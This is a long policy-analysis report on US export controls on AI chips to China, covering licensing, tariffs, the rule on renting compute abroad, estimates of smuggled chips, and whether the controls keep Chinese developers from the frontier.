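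Chinese cloud companies face an extra restriction. They must promise that neither they nor the customers who rent their H200s will transfer model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which is hard to reconcile with this promise, but the rule doesn't mention such models.

The more lenient review applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. By default, BIS still refuses to license shipments straight from Taiwan to China or sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to own H200s in Shanghai but not in Kuala Lumpur.

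### How the government collects its 25%

TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them to the United States for testing before it can send them to China. The government collects its payment at that point, as an import tariff. This avoids a legal problem, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

President Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026 in a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Importers pay 25% of the chips' value unless the chips are for US data centres, research, start-ups or several other domestic uses. They cannot reclaim the duty when they export the chips again, although many other tariffs allow this.

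The tariff covers only two narrow performance ranges, which White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* concludes are meant for the H200 and the MI325X. The H200 range is a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The H100 has a similar TPP but slower memory, so it appears to qualify for the same licence review without owing the 25% tariff.

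### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that US export controls barred it from buying. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies such as Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented capacity to Chinese technology companies.

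BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. The rule regulates rental contracts only indirectly. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with a significant amount of compute. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator may need the licence instead.

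Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The official text covers data centres "wherever located", so it applies equally to one in Norway or Japan that serves a Chinese developer. Some press accounts are misleading on this point. For example, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes new restrictions on data centres in countries under US arms embargoes.

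"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster between neighbouring buildings.

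At 25% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. DeepSeek's V4 Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24, so training it on that many chips would take about 600 days. The threshold is therefore far too low for a competitive training run, but high enough for many experiments or for serving a model to a modest number of users. A developer might also rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres, which wouldn't help much with pretraining but could provide a lot of research compute.

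Above the threshold, BIS reviews applications case by case. A Chinese company trying to buy the same chips for its own overseas subsidiary faces a stricter standard, a presumption of denial. The text sets no performance ceiling like the one for H200 sales, so BIS could in principle approve rentals of Nvidia's newest chips.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users or products for online shoppers. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. Some of China's largest AI developers also run shopping or video services, so they can still rent large numbers of chips for that work. Data centres will have to check that these customers don't use the same chips to train language models.

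BIS now also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. The requirement applies no matter who rents the chips, but no licence is needed if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or French company needs one. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

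The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already provided Chinese companies with more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which could cut off their supply of new chips. Some shipments already on the way had a 30-day grace period. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the threshold or the definition of linked data centres.

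BIS also tightened the January 2025 rule for chip manufacturers. TSMC and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show that a processor is not a restricted AI chip if its designer comes from a country that needs a licence to buy such chips. This will make it harder for Chinese companies to design their own AI chips and have them made abroad.

The Commerce Department may not have wanted the rule. BIS stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and saw it as evidence that the White House had forced Commerce to act, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also accused Commerce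 of blocking action for months. Much of the policy depends on case-by-case decisions, so this disagreement could affect how strictly the government applies it.

### The order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the government briefly applied export controls to finished models as well. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

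The June order was a large departure from earlier practice because it restricted the use of a model through an ordinary online service. BIS had long held that a company did not export software by letting foreigners use it on a US server, as long as they couldn't download it. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on models covered only the export of weights.

The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department first reviewed the national security concerns. Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that each model would return to its own group of users.

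The order is no longer in force, but it showed that the government could take a frontier model off the market at short notice. Unlike a chip control, the order left Anthropic with all its chips and able to continue its research, but the company could not earn revenue from its two best models. A longer suspension could have made it harder to pay for the next training run.

### Bills in Congress

The November rule applies only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas appears to fall outside it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let BIS close this gap by giving it explicit power to control remote access. BIS could then require a licence for the rental, wherever the chips were and whenever the data centre had bought them. BIS would decide which rentals to restrict.

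The MATCH Act is a bill on chipmaking equipment. Chinese factories can still buy some advanced machines from companies in allied countries, particularly the Netherlands and Japan. The bill would press those governments to adopt restrictions as strict as the US ones, and would extend US controls to their companies' machines if they did not. It would have little immediate effect on the chips Chinese developers can buy or rent, but it could limit how many chips China makes in later years.

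### What developers can buy and rent

The table shows how the rules apply to three kinds of developer in December 2026. "Advanced chips" are those above the 2023 thresholds. The Gulf row covers companies from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and the European row covers companies from countries such as France and Germany. A European company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department granted licences for two Gulf developers, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. These chips are much faster than any a Chinese company can expect to buy.

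| Developer | Buying advanced chips | Renting advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | In China, H200-class chips with a licence, which BIS decides case by case. BIS presumes it will refuse faster chips, and any advanced chips for use abroad. | Abroad, up to 12 million TPP per data centre or linked group without a licence. Above that, the chip supplier or data centre needs one, except for recommender systems. |
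| Gulf | Any advanced chip, with a licence. | No licence to rent, though a data centre in the Gulf needs one to import its chips. |
| European | No licence for use in Europe. A licence for use in the Gulf or the five added countries. | No licence. |

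## Have the controls kept Chinese developers behind?

US export controls have reduced the compute that Chinese developers can get, but by much less than you would expect from the rules alone, because Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in other countries and smugglers brought more into China. It's harder to show that the controls have held back Chinese models. A delay of about three months would be enough to explain why three Chinese companies narrowly missed the frontier group in early 2026, but the smaller of the three were also short of money.

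Supporters argue that the controls reduce Chinese compute, that less compute weakens or delays Chinese models, and that fewer Chinese companies therefore reach the frontier. The argument can fail at any step. A company might find other chips, learn to manage with fewer, or fall short of the frontier for reasons unrelated to chips.

### Where Chinese developers get compute

The first two rows of the table are Epoch AI estimates from earlier in this report. The rental figure comes from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The Huawei range is a calculation explained below.

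| Source | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, except smuggled ones | Just over 1 million | End of 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (range 290,000–1.6 million) | Through 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | About 1 million | 2026 |
| New Huawei chips | 0.6–1.1 million | 2026 production |

The table's Chinese total of about 3.3 to 3.8 million is only a rough guide, because it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers' 2026 production and any chips bought from Nvidia or smuggled in 2026. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If its compute quadrupled again in 2026, it would end the year with about 7 million, roughly twice the table's Chinese total.

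### Chips made in China

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) project that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Its main chip for the year, the Ascend 950, is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Because its chips are both fewer and slower, Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia.

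Estimates of Huawei's output in H100-equivalents depend on how analysts rate the chips. Taking Huawei's output as a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's gives about 600,000, if all of Nvidia's chips are as fast as the B300. Counting each of 1.5 million Huawei chips as half an H100 gives 750,000. Another Epoch AI study rates the older Ascend 910C at 0.76 of an H100, and at that rate 1.5 million chips would count as 1.1 million. A new chip shouldn't score lower than its predecessor, so the studies probably compare the chips on different kinds of arithmetic.

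According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei would have less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. This is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's figures, which imply that a hundredfold increase would give Huawei four times Nvidia's 2026 output. The Council probably started from a much lower estimate of Huawei's production.

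The controls explain a good part of Huawei's difficulty. Its chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it can't fit as many transistors on a chip as TSMC can. SMIC instead uses older machines to print each fine pattern in several passes, which spoils more chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from early 2025, cites a Financial Times report, based on anonymous sources, that the usable share of Ascend chips had risen from 20% to 40% in a year. That increase suggests SMIC could improve a lot without new machines.

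Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory. In its full study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, when Chinese factories should be making more of it. Nvidia also gets more computing from each gigabyte, and Epoch AI expects that advantage to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives a 99-fold gap, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory on top of its domestic supply, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's compute.

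The same multiplication for 2026 gives a gap of around 200 times, far more than 25 times. Stockpiled memory may explain some of the difference. Rhodium Group notes that Western media reported the US plan to restrict this memory six months before the rule appeared in December 2024, which gave Huawei plenty of time to stock up.

### The Horinger data centre

One of the largest collections of Huawei chips is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's capacity from satellite images. The number, type and size of the cooling units on each building were used to calculate how much heat they could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. Buildings in the north of the site had few cooling towers and probably contain ordinary servers. Four others had enough cooling for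 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and the coloured "ghosts" that moving fans leave in an image. They concluded that three of the four were in use. To estimate the number of chips, they assumed that Huawei filled each building with the models it was selling four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

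SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. The example of a large training run in early 2026 used 468,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. Horinger would need about 580 days to do the same work, even if it served no other customers and used its chips equally well. Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They may have missed some, but there is no sign of a Chinese cluster that could complete such a run within six months.

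Horinger is also expensive for the compute it provides. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capital cost at $6.4 billion and its power capacity at 170 megawatts. That is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly $50,000 in Anthropic's financing deals. The site also provides about half as much compute per megawatt as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than a third of what the 2026 example needed.

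Chinese chips are also harder to program. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable, poorly documented and buggy, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that six leading companies still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives. This evidence is indirect because job postings only show which skills a company wants.

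These problems probably don't rule out training a large model on Chinese chips. The technology company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If those chips were about as fast as the 910C, they could perform 8 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at 25% utilisation. That's about eight times the estimated compute used to train DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but less than a tenth of the 10^27 operations in the example.

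### Chips rented abroad

Chinese developers could not legally buy Nvidia's newest chips, but they could use large clusters of them in overseas data centres. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in the development of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model. Kimi K3 beat every other open-weight model in the British and American government tests in July.

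Before November 2026, the controls barely restricted these rentals, so the strength of a model like Kimi K3 is weak evidence of how Chinese developers would do if the controls did limit their compute. It mainly shows that they could do well with access to Nvidia chips.

Rentals were also growing quickly. ServerNews gives a forecast of 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2026 figure. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI compute by then. If both are right, Chinese companies would have had about 8.4 million H100-equivalents in total. Both forecasts came out before the new rule.

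Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates the combined effect of closing the main gaps in the controls. In its strict scenario, the United States enforces its rules on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. The US advantage in compute would then be 12-fold in 2027 instead of 6-fold, leaving Chinese companies with about half as much compute as under looser enforcement.

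### Smuggled chips

In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells data on the chip supply chain. Much of their evidence is private, but they also cite public trade statistics, in which the servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times those Taiwan reports sending to China.

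The mismatch arises because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a company sends a Taiwanese server to Malaysia and then on to China, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. Many of these servers could be ordinary ones that China can legally buy, so Nanos and colleagues also looked at prices. The trade through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit in 2026, which they argue only AI servers could explain. They found at least $11 billion of suspicious trade that year.

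Epoch AI's economists used a similar method for Malaysia alone. Stewart reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, at $80,000 to $150,000 per unit, which is in the price range of AI servers. Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling, though Epoch AI cautions that it isn't proof.

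The SemiAnalysis total is much larger partly because it covers every route and a longer period. The estimates can be roughly compared in gigawatts using Anthropic's financing deal, in which about a gigawatt of Google's chips cost $34.5 billion. At that price, the $3.2 billion would buy about 0.09 gigawatts and the $11 billion about 0.32. Smuggled chips probably cost more, so the true capacity could be smaller.

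Public trade data therefore support roughly 0.4 of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on SemiAnalysis's private sources and on other routes, including re-exports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest source. Their total isn't implausible, because at OpenAI's ratio of about 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, 1.5 gigawatts equals 1.35 million H100-equivalents, which is about twice Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 but within its range.

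### Chip shortages and small budgets

Several Chinese developers have complained about chip shortages. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the controls significantly hindered its progress, according to Rhodium Group's 2025 report. In November 2026, Alibaba warned that the new rule could affect its plans for overseas data centres. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training of its next models.

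Companies have reasons to exaggerate how much the controls hurt them. A developer may prefer to blame the controls for a late model, and its complaints could help persuade the US government to relax them. Tencent's statement is stronger evidence than most because Lau was giving shareholders bad news about Tencent's own products. The reports about Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) come from unnamed insiders.

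A lack of money also limits Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The two companies could not have closed that gap from their own sales, even with unrestricted access to Nvidia chips. Most Chinese developers earn little from AI, according to figures Stewart reported in October 2026.

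| Company | Annualised AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

At these rates, the six Chinese companies together earn about $5.5 billion in six months, less than the roughly $6.5 billion Anthropic spent on research compute alone in the first half of 2026. A year of Z.ai's revenue would cover less than two-thirds of the $2.9 billion example run, and the company would also have to pay for experiments and salaries.

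Unlike the start-ups, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large businesses outside AI. Alibaba had total revenue of about $41 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and invested $7.6 billion, largely in AI infrastructure. It could pay for a competitive training run without earning anything from its models. Access to chips is more likely to be the main obstacle for these companies, so the controls probably affect them more directly than they affect the start-ups.

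Revenue and compute also affect each other. A company with too few chips can't serve as many customers, so the controls may be one reason Chinese AI revenue is low. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang says that American laboratories attract researchers from China with higher salaries and more compute. If so, the controls may also cause Chinese developers to lose some staff.

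### The argument over DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as the o1 model OpenAI had introduced four months earlier, at roughly 4% of the price. Many critics saw R1 as proof that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company with limited hardware had nearly caught up through better engineering.

One reply is that DeepSeek got many of its chips before October 2023, when Chinese companies could still legally buy Nvidia's H800. On this view, R1 showed what a company could do with chips that the October 2023 rule later blocked, and the rule's effects would appear only later. Rhodium Group notes that estimates of how many chips DeepSeek had varied widely, and that the company may also have had some H100s.

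Even V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in 2026, had a final training run small enough for an old cluster. Ten thousand H800s could perform the run's estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations in about 45 days at 25% utilisation, or 76 days at 15%. This doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used, and its experiments probably needed several times as much compute as the final run. But releasing a strong model more than two years after the ban isn't proof that DeepSeek found a new supply of chips.

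Rhodium Group also argued that developers still need large amounts of compute despite DeepSeek's efficiency. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American developers could use them too, with far more chips. This is the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the US advantage in total compute would still matter. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model and use AI more widely in its economy. That is a good reason to look beyond benchmark scores, but it doesn't support the claim that the controls limit the number of frontier developers, because a Chinese company with an equally good model would still count as one.

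The debate is harder to settle because the controls did not work as intended. BIS officials expected them to matter more as US data centres filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which began to arrive in late 2024. But Chinese developers could then rent cutting-edge Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, so the shortage was much less severe than officials had predicted.

### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

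Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other critics argue that tighter controls push China to develop its own chips sooner. They would rather sell American chips to China so that its developers stay dependent on them. Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips eventually. According to Rhodium Group, US policymakers had come to accept faster Chinese self-reliance as a downside of the controls by early 2025.

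Chinese companies seem to be spending more on domestic chips. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Tencent might move up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion, on Nvidia chips. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance plans to spend more on its own designs while still buying from the Chinese suppliers Huawei and Cambricon.

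But more orders won't quickly produce more chips, because Chinese factories already can't keep up with demand. The November rule also made it harder to use foreign factories. Reuters reported that TSMC had suspended some orders for advanced chips from Chinese designers and was generally steering those designers towards much older manufacturing processes. The controls increase demand for Chinese chips while limiting access to the machines, memory and foreign factories needed to make them.

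The extra money could matter more over several years, as companies build factories and improve their designs. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, which could partly make up for SMIC's older machines, but its AI chips won't use this technique until 2030. Nvidia expects to use a similar one in 2028.

In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the US compute advantage rises from 12-fold in 2027 to 17-fold in 2030 if China's domestic chip production grows slowly, but falls to 5-fold if it grows quickly. That is less than the 6-fold advantage expected in 2027 without stricter enforcement. The critics could therefore be right about the long run even if the controls work well at first. But their argument also depends on the controls causing much of the growth in Chinese production, and China might have built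 up its chip industry anyway.

### First effects of the remote-access rule

The November rule was less than three weeks old in early December, and data centres with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Most of the effects so far come from companies preparing for the rule or trying to avoid legal trouble.

Lenders reacted quickly. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. None of the loans had been cancelled. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The two figures may overlap.

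Suppliers have also become more cautious. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. Some data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) expect tighter scrutiny to slow its growth.

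The effects on developers are less certain. Z.ai had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but now aims for the end of the year, and the new restrictions could push it into 2027, KIberblick reports. Moonshot's releases could be a year or more apart instead of six months if it loses all overseas compute. At the average pace of progress since late 2024, an extra six months would set Moonshot back seven points on Epoch AI's index, equal to the full range of scores in the frontier group.

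Z.ai missed its schedule within days of the rule taking effect, so the rule is unlikely to be the only cause of the delay. Nvidia had already started to restrict rentals. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported on 7 November that Nvidia wanted its cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Parekh notes that the US government and American AI companies moved against smuggling, rentals and distillation in the same month. A Chinese model released late in 2027 could therefore reflect a shortage of chips, less distillation from American models, or both.

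Chinese companies don't seem able to replace everything they lose. Three sources told Reuters that Chinese cloud providers' total investment in AI would probably slow, and one expected Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. If companies could simply switch to domestic chips, they would have less reason to cut their plans.

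SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese developers to train their models at home and run the finished ones abroad. The rule makes this attractive because the compute data centres can still provide without a licence is more useful for running models than for training them. Developers could then save their own chips for research, which would reduce the rule's effect on their models.

### How much of the lag do the controls explain?

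The evidence is strongest for the controls' effect on hardware. SMIC can't buy the best chipmaking machines, Huawei can't freely buy memory, and Nvidia can't legally sell its fastest chips to China. Chinese companies have paid smugglers and foreign data centres to get around these limits, which they would have had much less reason to do if they could have bought the chips directly.

The effect on models is harder to isolate, because companies with free access to Nvidia chips have also fallen behind. Amazon owns far more compute than any Chinese developer, yet in early December its Ergo model was about six months behind the leaders, nearly twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The French company Mistral can buy Nvidia chips without a licence, but in 2025 its largest known training run was less than a tenth the size of the leader's. A lag of several months is therefore normal even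 without export controls. Still, Moonshot might have been even closer to the leaders if the controls had not limited its access to chips.

Even a small delay from the controls could change the number of frontier developers. In the first half of 2026, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot missed the frontier cut-off by one to three points on Epoch AI's index, or about one to two and a half months at the average rate of progress. If the controls delayed all three companies by three months, the frontier group would have had seven members without the controls instead of four. DeepSeek was about four months short, so it would still have missed the cut-off without a delay of that length. If lack of money was the main obstacle for Z.ai and Moonshot, perhaps only Alibaba would have joined. The scores are too uncertain to establish how many companies, if any, the controls kept out of the group.

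## How would looser controls change who can train frontier models?

Looser controls could plausibly bring two or three more Chinese companies to the frontier, but those companies would need far more chips than they got from the first relaxation. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government licensed the sale of 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies. Companies in mainland China seem to have received only tens of thousands, mainly because Beijing restricted imports. Letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad again would probably help more developers than selling them older chips would. The approved sales to the Gulf are too small to create a new frontier developer there.

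### A simple test for entry

One way to estimate who could join the frontier is to compare a company's chips with the leader's:

share = chips the company can gather in the window ÷ chips the leader has at the end of it

The company passes if its share reaches a chosen fraction. A tenth would match the factor-of-ten test that Kumar and Manning used for training runs. Half would be closer to the compute that frontier developers had. Of the four companies with a model near the top in early 2026, Meta had the smallest share at the end of 2025, when its AI laboratory had about 57% as much compute as OpenAI. SpaceXAI had 36% and did not have a model near the top.

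Developers need more than chips, as the contrast between Amazon and Moonshot shows. The test is therefore a better guide to whether a company could afford to compete on scale than to whether it would succeed.

### Three million H200s

In December 2025, just after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated the effects of large sales in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*. He estimated that selling three million H200s to China in 2026 would at least triple the compute China could add domestically that year, and could let DeepSeek and other developers close the gap with the leading American laboratories. At that volume, China would account for roughly the same share of Nvidia's revenue as before the controls.

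The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would provide more compute than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's projections for Huawei suggest that this many H200s would have roughly three to five times the combined peak speed of all the chips Huawei expects to make in 2026.

An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If its stock quadruples in a year, it reaches 6.8 million. Suppose five Chinese companies divide the H200s equally, or one company buys them all:

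3,000,000 ÷ 5 = 600,000 chips each

600,000 ÷ 6,800,000 ≈ 9% of the leader's stock

3,000,000 ÷ 6,800,000 ≈ 44% of the leader's stock

This only illustrates scale, since real buyers would not take equal shares. The number of companies that could pass also depends heavily on the chosen fraction. At 10%, each company needs 680,000 chips, so the sale could supply four. At 25%, each needs 1.7 million, so only one could pass. No company could reach 50% with these chips alone.

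Six hundred thousand chips is still a lot. SpaceXAI had about that many at the end of 2025, enough to finish the earlier example of a large early-2026 training run in 78 days. But competitive runs keep growing. A year later, the equivalent run would be four times as large and take 312 days, far longer than the six-month window. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut this to as little as 156 days, but the final run would use every chip, leaving none for experiments.

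### How much the assumptions matter

| Assumption changed | Five equal buyers, each | One buyer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 44% |
| The leader's compute triples instead of quadrupling | 12% | 59% |
| The leader uses half its chips for research, the buyers use all of theirs | 18% | 88% |
| Each buyer already has 700,000 H100-equivalents | 19% | 54% |
| Nvidia and AMD sell 890,000 chips instead of three million | 3% | 13% |
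| Another year passes without sales, and the leader quadruples again | 2% | 11% |

Fourfold growth is a reasonable assumption for 2026, though perhaps slightly high. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which implies that OpenAI's power capacity would grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Newer chips also do more work per watt. Measuring after six months instead of a year makes no difference if the chips arrive steadily, because the buyers would have half their chips by then and the leader would have half its year-end total.

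The research row matters most for companies with few customers. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users in 2025, so a developer that used all its compute for research would be closer to OpenAI in research compute than its total stock suggests. But it would also give up revenue that could pay for its next model.

The row for existing chips overstates the five companies' compute, because it divides the rough Chinese total of 3.5 million H100-equivalents equally among them, although many other organisations use some of it. By this estimate, each of the five would have about 10% of the leader's stock without any H200s. The sale would nearly double that but still leave them far below Meta's 57%.

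The lower sales figure is closer to what the US government allowed. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, estimated that the January rule's volume limit would permit about 890,000 chips and concluded that they could seriously boost Chinese frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites a similar estimate of just under a million, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year.

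An extra 890,000 chips would increase China's total compute by about a quarter, so it was reasonable to expect a serious boost for the country as a whole. But the chips would do little to create new frontier developers if they were divided among five companies. One company would have to buy three-quarters of them to reach even a tenth of OpenAI's projected stock.

The last row shows why the effect of a single sale doesn't last. The buyer's H200s keep working, but if the leader keeps quadrupling its computing power each year, the buyer's falls by three-quarters relative to the leader's in a year. To hold its position, the buyer would need four times as many chips the next year, which neither government has promised to allow.

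### Which companies could pay?

The price of a licensed H200 isn't public, but prices in China give a rough guide. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s in late October, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out at about $37,500 per chip, including its share of the server. At that price, 600,000 chips would cost $22.5 billion, compared with about $67 billion at the October price.

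Alibaba could probably pay the lower sum. It has recently been investing at a rate of about $30 billion a year, and it would have to spend three-quarters of that on H200s or find more money.

ByteDance and Tencent could also afford very large orders. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that these two companies and Alibaba had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That averages almost $12 billion per company, about half the cost of 600,000 H200s. Tencent's plans for 2027 were smaller, however, with a minimum of $4.5 billion for Nvidia chips, which would buy about 120,000 H200s.

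DeepSeek and Moonshot could not pay for the chips from their own sales. Each has about $1.0 billion in annualised revenue, enough to buy 27,000 H200s if it spent the money on nothing else. Renting 600,000 chips for 100 days at the $2.60 an hour used earlier would cost $3.7 billion. They would need very wealthy investors, or a larger company willing to provide the chips.

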